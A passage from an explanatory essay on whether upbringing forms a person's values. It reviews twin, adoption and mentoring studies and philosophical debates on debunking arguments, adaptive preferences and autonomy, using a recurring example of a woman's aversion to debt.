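The share moves towards two-thirds, or 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), from any mixed starting point and then stays there. Neither trait dies out, so differences in upbringing can maintain different values within a society indefinitely.

This result depends on the details. If there are three traits, left, right and centre, and parents at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre, the moderates eventually disappear. If instead each child's trait is an average of the parent's and society's, everybody ends up alike. In another version that Bisin and Verdier survey, parents may teach a stricter standard than their own to offset the influence of the child's friends. Ruth's parents might have done this while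 privately thinking a small mortgage acceptable.

In the bottom row of the table, 91% of debt-averse parents have a debt-averse child, although their teaching succeeds only 6% of the time. Nearly all of those children would have picked up the trait from the neighbours anyway. A researcher could correct for this by comparing them with the children of parents who are relaxed about debt, but the model leaves out genetic inheritance. If children inherited a tendency to dislike debt, the researcher would mistake that inheritance for successful teaching.

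### Why likeness is weak evidence

Children resemble their parents in their attitudes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2021) notes that more than 100 reports over 60 years have found an association between parents' social and political attitudes and their children's. The political scientist Peter Hatemi, who co-wrote the 2021 research on children's perception and motivation, complained to PsyPost that "researchers have simply treated parent-child correlation as evidence of parent-to-child transmission" (*Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*).

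Genes are the most obvious alternative explanation. Parents who raise their biological children also pass on their genes, so a cautious mother may have a cautious son whatever she teaches him.

Parents and children can also share values because they share circumstances. Oyserman reports that parents of higher socioeconomic status value self-direction in their children more than other parents do, a finding that researchers have verified in 122 societies. Schwartz observed that a job can also strengthen that value. A lawyer's daughter who becomes a lawyer may share her mother's love of independence because they do the same kind of work, even if her mother never taught it to her.

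Children can also influence their parents. *One way or another…or both*, which studied attitudes of inclusion among adolescents and their parents, treats the family as a system whose members depend on one another. A teenager who argues about immigration every night may eventually persuade her father, and a survey taken afterwards would show that they agree.

Parents also seem to resemble their children more in some values than in others. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* describes a study of 98 students and their parents in East Germany. The generations were closer on what Schwartz calls self-transcendence (caring for others) than on self-enhancement (power and achievement). Any of the explanations above could account for this pattern. To find out how much parenting contributes, researchers need to study families in which these causes don't all occur together.

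### Twins

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that differ between people. In the simplest version, people differ because of their genes (h²), because of surroundings that twins share (c²), and because of everything else, including errors of measurement (e²). The correlation between identical twins should then be h² + c², and the correlation between fraternal twins ½h² + c². Subtracting one from the other gives

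h² = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

c² = 2 × fraternal − identical

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, report correlations from an earlier German study of two attitudes, after correction for measurement error. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for collective security and established conventions, and resembles Schwartz's values of security, conformity and tradition. Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between groups and for one's own group over others. The formulas give these rough estimates:

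| Attitude | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared surroundings | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Social dominance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 8% | 58% | 34% |

Authoritarian people tend to marry each other, and the correlation in authoritarianism between the twins' parents was 0.45. This makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the formulas assume, so the table's estimates are too high for shared surroundings and too low for genes. When the earlier study accounted for this, its estimates for shared surroundings fell. Most of the remaining effect was specific to the twins' own generation, which suggests influences such as shared friends more than parents.

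These percentages describe differences between people, not the makeup of one person's values. If every family in a town taught its children that debt is shameful, and every child believed it, upbringing would explain none of the differences in how those children feel about debt, even though it had shaped how all of them feel. Similarly, a comparison of German families cannot measure the effect growing up in Germany had on all of them. Oyserman reports that changes in a society can change its values rapidly, and a population's genes cannot change that fast. So twin studies may well understate how much a person's surroundings matter when we compare her with people from other times and places.

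Kandler and colleagues' own study included parents and other siblings as well as twins, making 5,089 people from 1,440 families. Participants rated how far they agreed with four statements for each attitude, such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." With parents in the data, it is possible to separate the home that parents provide from the genes they pass on. In the model, the home contributes

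x = m² + f² + 2mfμ

to the differences between people, where *m* and *f* are the strengths of the mother's and father's non-genetic influence and μ is the correlation between the parents. If *m* and *f* were both 0.2 and μ were 0.45, then x would be 0.116, or about 12% of the total. The third term is there because parents who agree reinforce each other.

The model also estimates passive gene–environment correlation, which arises when a child's genes and home influence the child in the same direction because both come from the same parents. Ruth may have inherited a cautious temperament from parents whose caution also kept the household out of debt, and there is no good way to divide that part of her upbringing between nature and nurture.

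Kandler and colleagues found that parents had a significant non-genetic influence on authoritarianism, and that passive gene–environment correlation accounted for another 17% of the differences. They found neither effect for social dominance. Experiences that other family members did not share accounted for 37% of the differences in social dominance, compared with 14% in authoritarianism. The total genetic contribution was about the same for both attitudes, which contradicts the low figure for social dominance in the table above.

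They suggest that people who live together need to agree about order and obedience, whereas attitudes to other social groups matter more outside the home. That is plausible, but two attitudes are far too few to test it. The scales were also short and not very internally consistent, scoring 0.59 and 0.50 out of a maximum of 1.

The ten values in Schwartz's model also seem to be partly genetic. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, cite twin studies showing that values and personality share some genetic causes. They also scored participants for genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. The link between this score and the ten values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle. We would expect this pattern if an inherited temperament drew people towards the values on one side of the circle and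 away from those on the other. A child who worries easily may develop a horror of debt without inheriting that specific fear, just because she finds her parents' warnings about debt more convincing than her sister does.

### Adopted children

Adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and are raised by another, so shared genes can't explain why they resemble the parents who raised them. Willoughby and colleagues studied seven political attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. They found that both parents influenced most of these attitudes, genetically and by other means. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of the home were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

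This is probably the strongest evidence for step 3. The children had reached an age at which most people have long since left home, and their upbringing still made a detectable difference. But the difference varied from one attitude to another, and not in the way one might guess, since religion is something that many parents make a deliberate effort to teach. (How religious people are is a different matter from which religion they belong to, and a child cannot inherit the Lutheran catechism.)

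*Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting* found that Swedish adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote. If this holds more generally, no fixed percentage could describe how much upbringing matters, because the same home affects some children more than others.

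Adoptive homes may also be unusually alike, which would make upbringing look less important than it is. Discover's *Some non-effects of adoption* quotes a comparison of 409 adoptive families with 208 others, in which parents' disinhibitory problems (those involving poor self-control) varied 41% less among the adoptive families. This matters for step 3 only if such problems affect children's values, and they may not. Even so, adoption studies may not cover the whole range of childhoods.

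### Leaving home

Some research has found that genes have more influence on people's political views as they move from adolescence into adulthood, even as they gain experience. According to Kandler and colleagues, a 2009 study by Hatemi and others found that genes explained very little of the variation in how liberal or conservative adolescents were, but a substantial part of it after the age of 21. An earlier study of conservatism found a similar pattern, and in 2020 a German study reported larger genetic effects on left–right orientation in young adults than in adolescents.

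The usual explanation is that young people who live at home must accept the surroundings their families provide. Once they leave, they can choose their own, and *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* describes how they are drawn to surroundings that match their inherited traits. A temperamentally cautious student picks cautious friends, who reinforce her caution. Statistically this counts as a genetic effect, but much of it works through experience. If so, Anna may have followed her parents' rule until she was eighteen and then found people who borrowed as readily as she did.

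Kandler and colleagues preregistered the prediction that genetic effects on authoritarianism and social dominance would also increase with age. They compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, but found no significant increase. Surroundings that only the twins shared had a negligible effect on authoritarianism at 15 but a significant one in the two older groups. The researchers suspect that twins talk more about politics, with each other and with their friends, once they are old enough to vote.

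Their study does not refute the earlier ones, because it had limited power to detect differences between age groups and measured different attitudes. The three groups were also born in different years, so the study could not separate the effects of getting older from those of growing up at a different time. But for authoritarianism, social surroundings seem to have mattered more after adolescence than during it, so it is risky to say that the effects of upbringing fade in adulthood and leave only those of genes.

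### Mentors assigned at random

Twin and adoption studies rely on many assumptions about how families work. Randomized experiments need fewer, because children are assigned to different environments at random. Researchers can't randomly assign children to parents, but they can change other parts of an upbringing.

In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) found that elementary school children behaved more prosocially, meaning with more concern for others, if their families had higher socioeconomic status, their mothers interacted with them more intensively, or their mothers were prosocial themselves. Any of these links could be genetic. The researchers then used a programme that gave randomly chosen children a mentor for one year. The mentored children became significantly more prosocial than the rest. Kosse and colleagues report in their 2017 working paper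 that the effect lasted in data that included a follow-up after two years.

The children's genes and their parents' income cannot explain this result, because on average both were the same in the two groups. So at least one part of upbringing, in the broad sense that includes adults outside the family, affects how much children care about others. The result also counts against equating upbringing with parents, since one year with an outsider was enough to make a difference.

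However, the experiment doesn't fully support step 3. The participants were still young two years later, and their concern for others could change before they had adult decisions to make. Children can also behave more generously without holding generosity as a standard. Some of the mentored children may have identified with what their mentors showed them, while others may have learned only how nice children are expected to behave.

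### What happens after childhood

If adults kept revising their values, upbringing would matter less as they grew older. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* describes two models sociologists have of what adults do. In an active updating model, changes in a person's attitudes persist, while in a settled dispositions model they are temporary and the person returns to a baseline.

Researchers can interview the same people several times to distinguish a lasting change in values from temporary variation around a settled view. Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth how strongly she disapproves of debt, on a scale from 1 to 5, and she says 4 in the first interview and 2 in the second. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for a third interview is about 2. If she has a settled view and was in an unusual mood on one of the two days, the two answers are equally informative, so 3 is a better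 guess.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, formalized the contrast between settled dispositions and active updating. They applied it to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The pattern was complex, but they concluded that settled dispositions fitted it somewhat better. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey used a different statistical method and found stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

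A stable baseline can come from genes as well as upbringing, and it could also form quite late, so its stability doesn't prove that childhood fixes people's values. *Uncovering the Source of Patrimonial Voting* calls the ages between 18 and 25 "impressionable years", when people develop attitudes in response to the wider economy and politics, and may share them with others of their generation. Someone who left school during a banking crisis might distrust debt for life even if her parents were comfortable borrowing.

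A survey that runs for only a few years can also miss changes that happen only a few times in a life. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that the evidence for stability comes from such short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones, in which people's attitudes changed after major life transitions. Lersch used six long-running panels to develop a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. Few of Ruth's answers will change permanently in the two years between interviews. Over thirty years she may marry, have children, lose a job or inherit a house, and some of these events could change her view of debt.

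People may also give stable answers about their values without ever having settled on a standard. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* asks whether people report durable opinions or put an answer together on the spot from whatever considerations they already hold. Answers put together this way could still be fairly stable if those considerations do not change much. Someone who agrees that obedience is one of the keys to a good life may be stating a principle she would defend, or repeating a phrase she has heard since childhood. This difficulty affects most of the evidence on upbringing, which comes from questionnaires.

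### A better version of step 3

"Upbringing forms a person's values" is too strong, because it leaves out causes that the evidence shows to be at work. It would be just as wrong to say that upbringing makes no lasting difference. Willoughby and colleagues found effects of the home in people over 30, and Kosse and colleagues produced an effect of their own by changing children's surroundings. A version that fits the evidence is:

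3. Upbringing, together with inherited temperament and later experience, forms a person's values, and how much it contributes differs from one value to another.

"Upbringing" has to include schools, friends and other adults, since parents are sometimes a minor influence. The evidence that upbringing forms values is stronger for political attitudes and concern for others than for personal values such as independence. Nobody has shown how much of Ruth's attitude to debt comes from her parents, and the question may have no answer for a single person, because her temperament could have affected how she interpreted what they told her.

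Two people with the same parents can still differ in what they value, and even identical twins who grow up together disagree about some things. So step 4 cannot mean that the same choices are rational for everyone with the same upbringing. If Anna cares more about seeing the world than about staying out of debt, a car loan may have been sensible for her, though it would be out of character for Ruth. And if Ruth's values change when she has children, so will the choices that are rational for her.

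Ruth's childhood is therefore only modest evidence of what she values. If we learn that her parents never borrowed money, we have some reason to expect that she will dislike debt. We would still have to ask her whether she endorses that standard or just feels uneasy about debt.

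## Whether the origin of a value counts against it

Critics who tell Ruth "You only think that because of your parents" are making a debunking argument, which treats the origin of a belief or value as a reason to trust it less. The philosopher G. A. Cohen applied this kind of argument to himself in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture he published in 2000. In 1961 he could have done graduate work at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because Europe sounded more adventurous than Massachusetts. His teachers there taught him to ask whether a statement is analytic, meaning true just because of what its words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), or synthetic, true for some more substantial reason. In his second year he read a famous article by W. V. O. Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, who argued that no truths are analytic. Cohen studied Quine's arguments carefully and decided they were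 not good.

Cohen also noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He couldn't believe this was a coincidence. Students at each university had been especially impressed by the reasons their own teachers gave. So in some sense Cohen believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that is no reason to think it sound.

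### Cohen's argument

Cohen grew up in a communist home in Montreal, and he was more worried about inherited political and religious convictions than about analytic truths. He imagines identical twins, separated at birth, who meet twenty years later. One is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each has heard the other's arguments before and knows how to answer them, but each realises that if their families had been swapped, she would now hold her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their beliefs, and that a plausible story about an imaginary twin should be just as troubling as a true one. He admitted that his own strict egalitarianism would be shaken by a twin who had grown up in a politically moderate home and was relaxed about a little inequality.

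His general argument runs as follows:

It is not rational to believe something if you know that you have no good reason to believe it rather than a rival view.

You have no good reason to prefer your belief to a rival one unless you are justified in thinking that your grounds are better than those of the people who hold the rival belief.

Many people who still hold the beliefs they were raised with know, or would quickly admit, that they differ from their opponents because of their upbringing and not because they have better grounds.

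D. So those beliefs are irrational.

Premise C covers only some of the beliefs that people owe to their upbringing. People raised to believe that the earth is round would have thought it flat if their parents had taught them that, but they can reasonably say that they have overwhelming grounds for their belief. Cohen also doesn't accuse anyone of believing things for no reason. The twins may both have thought hard about their faiths and drawn the right conclusions about everything on which Presbyterians and Catholics agree. Their upbringing explains only why one became a Presbyterian and the other a Catholic.

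Cohen rejects the reply that a community's grounds for its view may be better because its members know a deeper case for it than outsiders do. A lifelong Catholic has met more sophisticated defences of Catholicism than a Presbyterian has, but Cohen argues that she has no reason to think the Presbyterian lacks an equally deep case for Presbyterianism. At Oxford he had heard the best case for the analytic–synthetic distinction, but he could be fairly sure that Harvard students had heard an equally good case against it.

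Cohen was not certain that his argument was sound, and Martijn Boot calls it fallacious in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that shares Cohen's title. According to *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post about the Oxford case, we need to know how weighty each side's reasons are when considered impartially. If Cohen thinks the Harvard reasons are just as weighty as his own, and that each side is simply more familiar with its own, his belief is immediately in doubt. But it is hard to find an impartial way to consider the reasons, since Cohen had already considered Quine's and found them inadequate.

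### Evidence of error

Naming a belief's cause need not discredit the belief. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby is named Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason to hold it. Upbringing seems different because it can cause a belief without being a reason to hold it.

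White doubts that this difference matters in itself. He thinks Cohen's discovery is troubling because it shows that other intelligent, informed people disagree with Cohen, and that how they came to disagree adds nothing. To test this, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it had would side with Quine. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the worry is still about disagreement, since it comes from knowing that thoughtful people who studied at Harvard would reject the distinction.

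Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that people can have reason to distrust a belief that nobody disputes. If people discovered that a dictator had brainwashed them all into agreeing, they would all have grounds for doubt. In her view, disagreement and suspicious origins are two kinds of evidence that one has made a mistake. This also answers those who, like Ronald Dworkin, would say that if Cohen's reasons are good, he should count himself lucky to have gone to Oxford and keep his belief. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine can't just assume that the hypnotist knew and count herself lucky.

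Vavova's main example is an invented experiment. You watch a short video and then read data about whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly people. You find the data compelling and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained hidden cues for half of the participants, which made them find the data convincing. They can't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that you must have been in the other half because pet therapy does work. Yet an experimenter who read the same data could reasonably say that she was lucky not to see the cues. She knows that somebody may have biased her, as is possible for anyone, but you have evidence that the chance you were biased is 50%.

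Vavova generalises from this case that people should, as far as they can, revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think it is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it, so you can't use the data on pets to show that you read the data properly.

A stricter rule would require people to lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White pointed out that such rules lead to doubt about everything, since nobody can show that her reasoning is reliable without using it. He concluded that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova thinks this concedes too much. She thinks her more modest rule avoids general scepticism without relying on any such entitlement, because it applies only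 when there is evidence of error.

By her rule, the real Cohen should have been less confident. He thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind about that. Yet their students reached opposite conclusions, so something had misled one group, and he had no independent reason to think it wasn't his own. If Quine had been charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer dull, Cohen could have kept his belief by arguing that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by their teacher's charisma.

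### Ruth learns about the farm

Suppose Ruth asks her father why he never borrows, and he tells her for the first time that her grandparents mortgaged their farm to buy more land. Interest rates rose, two harvests failed, and the bank took the farm when he was eleven. Ruth's horror of debt began with that loss.

She inherited from this episode the belief that people who borrow are likely to lose their homes, and the value of owing nobody anything. The belief is open to the sort of criticism that Vavova describes. The loss of the farm is some evidence that borrowing is dangerous, but it is only one loan, and the family talks about it because it went wrong, leaving out the neighbours who borrowed and prospered. Ruth can also see, without assuming anything about mortgages, that a boy who watches a bank take his home may well grow up overestimating how often this happens. She therefore has an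 independent reason to distrust the estimate he passed on.

This could change her decision even if her values stay the same. Take the earlier utilities of 60 for a mortgaged house, 100 for a house without debt, 30 for renting and 0 for losing the house, and suppose she accepts that she has only a 5% chance of ever buying with cash. Saving then has an expected utility of 33.5. If her father's fear had led her to think she had a 50% chance of losing a mortgaged house, borrowing would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 = 30, so she should save. If she looks up the figures for people with her income and decides the risk is really 10%, the expected utility of borrowing rises to 54, so she should borrow.

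However, Ruth's father knows what it is like for a family to lose its home to a lender. Tom's parents, who have always found their mortgage an ordinary bill, probably don't. So Ruth may have learned at home how bad default is, even if she got a poor sense of how likely it is. Critics who dismiss her view because it came from a family disaster overlook this.

If Ruth can't decide which effect was stronger, she can find out more. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from gives a person reason to re-examine it but not to give it up. Ruth might consult a mortgage adviser and leave her savings where they are in the meantime.

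### When the target is a value

Cohen found questions about the origin of beliefs more unsettling than those about the origin of feelings. People expect to be able to defend what they believe, but few think they need grounds for being fond of the town they grew up in. Values are somewhere between the two. Ruth would defend the value she places on owing nobody anything as part of a good life, so it is more than a fondness, but it isn't obvious that she is making a claim about the world that could be false.

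Vavova's verdict on Cohen depends on there being a fact about the analytic–synthetic distinction. The two groups contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. If there is also a fact about how much independence matters in any good life, Ruth and Tom contradict each other in the same way. Ruth should then lose confidence in her value unless she has an independent reason to trust her family's judgement over his, and the same goes for Tom. But if each is only saying what they themselves will live by, they can both be right. Nothing then shows that either of them must have gone wrong, so the argument does not apply to Ruth.

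Cohen discusses an objection from Brian Barry that fits values better than beliefs. Two people who see the same play agree about its good and bad features but weigh them differently, so one admires it and the other doesn't. Barry saw nothing irrational in that. Cohen replied that they can comfortably go on disagreeing if each thinks she is the better judge, but that it becomes peculiar to do so if both attribute the difference to their backgrounds. His reply seems right for someone who says the play *is* good, but much less convincing for someone deciding whether to spend an evening on it, and Ruth's value mostly guides how she spends her own life.

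Not every value can be defended from the debunking argument by saying that people who reject it are merely different. Cohen thought unjust arrangements wronged the people who suffered from them, whatever anyone's parents had taught. He didn't regard equality as a personal standard, like a preference for going to bed early. People who make claims like his can't use this defence without giving up the claim that made the value matter to them. So the origin of a value is likely to be more of a threat to moral and political values than to ideas about how to run a household.

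Learning where a value came from can reveal a mistake even if there is no fact about which values are correct. Vavova uses "mistaken" broadly, to include being incoherent or violating one's own standards as well as believing something false. Ruth might find that she admired independence only because she thought borrowers usually ended up in trouble. Or she might find, on hearing about the farm, that what she took for a principle is her father's fear, and that she can't defend it when she is calm. In both cases the value fails by standards she already accepts, including Watson's test of what she would calmly endorse.

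As Watson's account implied, she can't examine all her values in this way at once. Cohen considers a proposal to abandon every religious and political conviction that owes too much to upbringing, and objects that most people would lose the convictions that structure their lives. Vavova finds a similar limit in an imagined case where everything Cohen believes rests on his belief in the analytic–synthetic distinction. To assess that belief independently, he would have to set aside all his other beliefs. He would then have nothing left to assess it with, so her rule does not require him to revise it.

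Discrediting Ruth's value also wouldn't show that Tom's is any better, because undermining one view doesn't support its opposite. Tom's ease with debt has a history too, and may come from parents who bought when houses were cheap and never missed a payment.

### Sour grapes

Some origins look bad for a more specific reason. Suppose that after the foreclosure, no bank would lend to the family for twenty years, and during that time they gradually came to say that only fools borrow. Ruth's contempt for loans would then come from people who could not get one.

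In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as the model of an adaptive preference, a preference shaped by a person's limited options, in *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983. The fox can be read as acquiring a false belief about the grapes, but on the more interesting reading his tastes have changed, so he makes no mistake and wants nothing he can't have.

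Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If somebody fences off the vineyard, the fox loses nothing by that measure because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so it seems wrong to justify the fence by pointing to his preferences. The instrumental view has a similar problem, because if rationality is only about reaching one's goals, the surest way to succeed is to want very little.

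Yet it is often wise to give up wanting what one can't have. The preface to the later edition of *Sour Grapes* contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists, who want their desires to fit the world and deliberately train themselves to that end. Their training looks like perfectly rational character planning. The fox has no such plan, and Elster thought that a drive working "behind his back" pulls his desires into line with his options.

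According to *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Elster's main objection to such preferences is that they are not autonomous. This could mean that they depend on the person not knowing what shaped them, so that she never had the chance to decide for herself. If that is the fault, Ruth can partly repair it. Once her father tells her about the banks, she knows about the influence and can ask whether she would still rather not borrow now that a bank would lend to her.

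Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised a different objection, which feminist philosophers have developed, about people who have adapted to deprivation, very often women in poor countries. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but fewer than 3% of the widows said that their health was ill or indifferent. The widows were not healthier, but they seem to have learned to expect so little that they had stopped noticing or complaining. They were reporting on their health rather than stating a preference, but someone who thinks she is well will not ask for a doctor. Nussbaum concluded that a government should decide what people are owed by asking what they are able to do and be, for instance whether they can read, eat properly and leave the house safely, rather than whether they are content.

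On Nussbaum's approach, an adaptive preference is bad mainly because of its object. A woman who accepts too little food has a bad preference even if she formed it with full awareness. Her history explains how she came to have the preference, but it isn't what makes the preference bad. This fits the distinction between coherence and substantive rationality, since the woman may be entirely coherent and the objection is that she has strong reasons to want more.

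Critics worry that this allows outsiders to overrule people they don't understand. Uma Narayan has argued that many women who comply with restrictive customs, such as veiling, are bargaining. They dislike parts of the custom and value others, and they get the best terms they can with the options open to them. Someone who treated their compliance as a deformed desire would misread both their values and their skill at pursuing them. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) takes up this concern and limits the worrying cases to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She thinks an outsider who suspects such a preference should start a conversation with the person who has it.

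Defenders of adaptive preferences argue that many of them are fully rational. Most people have adapted to their options in some way. A child who grows up far from the sea does not dream of sailing, and a student with no ear for music who comes to love carpentry is not deceiving herself. The defenders propose that a preference is worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection, but not if she would disown it.

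Ruth's value passes that test if she knows about the banks and still thinks that owing nobody anything is a good way to live. But the test is incomplete without a definition of reflection. A quick glance is not enough, because people can sincerely endorse preferences that make no sense, but requiring full information about every alternative would disqualify nearly everyone. The test is also weakest in the cases that most concerned Sen and Nussbaum, since a person who has learned to expect very little may endorse having very little. The evidence that something has gone wrong for her comes from her health and prospects, and her own verdict can't settle it.

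### The same values with a different history

All these cases involve differences besides history, such as a false belief, a poor outcome or a value the person can't defend. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele described a case without them. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who lives by values she developed herself. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too, so she publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more and hires brainwashers. They study Ann, conclude that her values explain her output, and secretly give Beth the same values while she sleeps, erasing any that would compete with them. Beth wakes up surprised by how much she wants to work, but on reflection she wholeheartedly endorses her new values.

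Ann and Beth now have the same values, goals and timetable. Step 4 implies that they are equally rational, which seems right as far as their choices go. When each decides whether to spend Saturday in the library, the brainwashing gives Beth no reason to decide differently from Ann. But Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she is unable to shed. He requires only that nobody has bypassed a person in this way, however else she came by her values.

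Harry Frankfurt took the opposite view, that what matters is whether a person identifies with the motives she acts on, and that how she came to identify with them is irrelevant. This is plausible because nobody chooses her starting point, and Ann's love of work might owe as much to a strict mother as Beth's does to the dean. If outside causes disqualify Beth, it is hard to say why they don't disqualify everybody.

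On Mele's account, upbringing usually differs from what the dean's team did to Beth. The team bypassed her existing capacity to evaluate things, whereas a young child has only begun to develop that capacity and will have years to use it. When Ruth was four and saw her father stiffen whenever a bill arrived, she had almost no such capacity to bypass. She has since had plenty of time to compare her family with Tom's, and she can probably change her mind about debt if she tries. Parents who deliberately kept their children from questioning anything would be acting much more like the dean.

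If somebody told Beth the truth, she would have good independent reason to doubt her values, because the dean chose them for the sake of the department's publications and took no interest in whether they suited her. Yet any review she makes will use the values he gave her, and by those values she is doing splendidly. Her old letters, or friends who remember how much she enjoyed her garden, would be better evidence than her own reflection. So present coherence leaves out something Beth has reason to care about. If autonomy is part of rationality, step 4 is false, because two people can be equally coherent and differ in rationality. If autonomy is a separate good, step 4 still holds, but we can infer less from it about how well a person is living than it first seemed.

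### Revising a value by reasoning

Most people who learn where their values came from are better off than Beth, because they can change some of them in response. It's easy to see how reasoning could change a goal that is only a means, but harder to see how it could change a final goal, one pursued for its own sake. If Ruth adopts a final goal for the sake of something else, it seems not to be final, and if she adopts it for the sake of nothing else, she seems to have no reason to adopt it.

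David Schmidtz tried to solve this puzzle in *Choosing Ends* (1994) by separating a person's reason for adopting a goal from her reason for pursuing it once she has it. He describes a kind of end that people achieve by coming to have other ends, and calls it "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery. For example, someone may want a career she can care about, and achieve that end by becoming devoted to medicine. She took up medicine to have such a career, but when she treats patients, she tries to make them well for their own sake. On this account, the instrumental view can explain how a person rationally acquires final goals, as long as she starts with at least one goal of the right kind, such as wanting something to live for.

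Suppose Ruth has accepted that she will never buy a house with cash, and a friend invites her to see the housing co-operative where he lives. The members share one mortgage. They mend each other's roofs and look after each other's children, and nobody keeps accounts. Ruth could use a home and some company, so by Schmidtz's reasoning she has reason to come to care about the place. She also notices that the members are at ease with owing each other things, and she suspects there is some good in this that she can't yet see.

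Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people in this position. Her example is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't fully explain why she is taking it, because her reason is the value of the music, which she doesn't yet hear. She may need to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate an understanding she doesn't have yet. Part of such a reason appeals to the person as she is now, like the chocolate, and part belongs to the person she is trying to become. Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, which is the pursuit of something a person already knows how to value, such as money or fame. The aspiring listener knows that her reason for taking the class isn't good enough yet, whereas a student who wanted only an easy grade would be satisfied with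 hers.

Ruth might begin by going to the co-operative on Saturdays because lunch is good and she likes her friend. One week somebody fixes her car, and instead of paying the same evening, as she always has, she makes herself leave the debt unpaid. She feels awful. If she is aspiring, she takes the feeling as a sign of how much she still has to change rather than as proof that she was right all along.

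Any such change faces a serious objection. If Ruth's earlier values already support being at ease with owing people, she is only working out what she valued all along, and her values have not really changed. If they don't, the change can't be rational by step 1, which measures actions against the goals she has. Her case looks especially bad because she would be weakening one of her own values.

Schmidtz can accept the first alternative. Ruth's earlier values were never only about debt, and her wish for a home and friends gives her a reason to acquire new final goals that her old self could recognise. But that reason would not favour this particular value over any other that brought her a home and friends. It would also count in favour of a pill that made her comfortable with debt overnight, which would take much less of her time. Most people would feel that Ruth had suffered a milder version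 of what happened to Beth, even if she took the pill willingly.

Callard's account explains that reaction better. Her aspirant wants to understand the value, so a pill that made Ruth comfortable without that understanding would not give her what she wanted. The drawback is that the aspirant's justification is incomplete at the start and comes partly from a value she will grasp only if she succeeds. A cult recruit could likewise say that he began with a vague sense that the members had something he lacked, found the early exercises painful, and now sees the point of everything the leader says.

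Callard can reply that the recruit hasn't learned to see value, because there was none there to see. That is probably the right reply, but it assumes that some things are worth valuing whatever a person currently values, and the instrumental view was meant to avoid that assumption. Its defenders can stop at saying that Ruth's change is rational by her later values and irrational by some of her earlier ones. Ruth still has to decide whether to go back next Saturday, and she can at least ask somebody who has left, which cult recruits are usually discouraged from doing.

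## What coherence requires and why

If Ruth keeps going to the co-operative, she may come to see some good in owing people favours while still thinking that she should owe nobody anything. Step 4 seems to imply that she would then be less rational than before, because her values would no longer fit together. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what coherence requires of her and whether she has any reason to care about being coherent.

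### Four requirements

Philosophers have proposed many requirements of coherence and argue about the details of nearly all of them. These four come up most often in discussions of action:

| Name | What rationality requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent intentions | You do not both intend to do something and intend not to do it. | Ruth intends to go to Anna's party and intends not to go. |
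| Means to ends | If you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you intend the means. | Ruth intends to buy the house and believes she must borrow to do so, but doesn't intend to borrow. |
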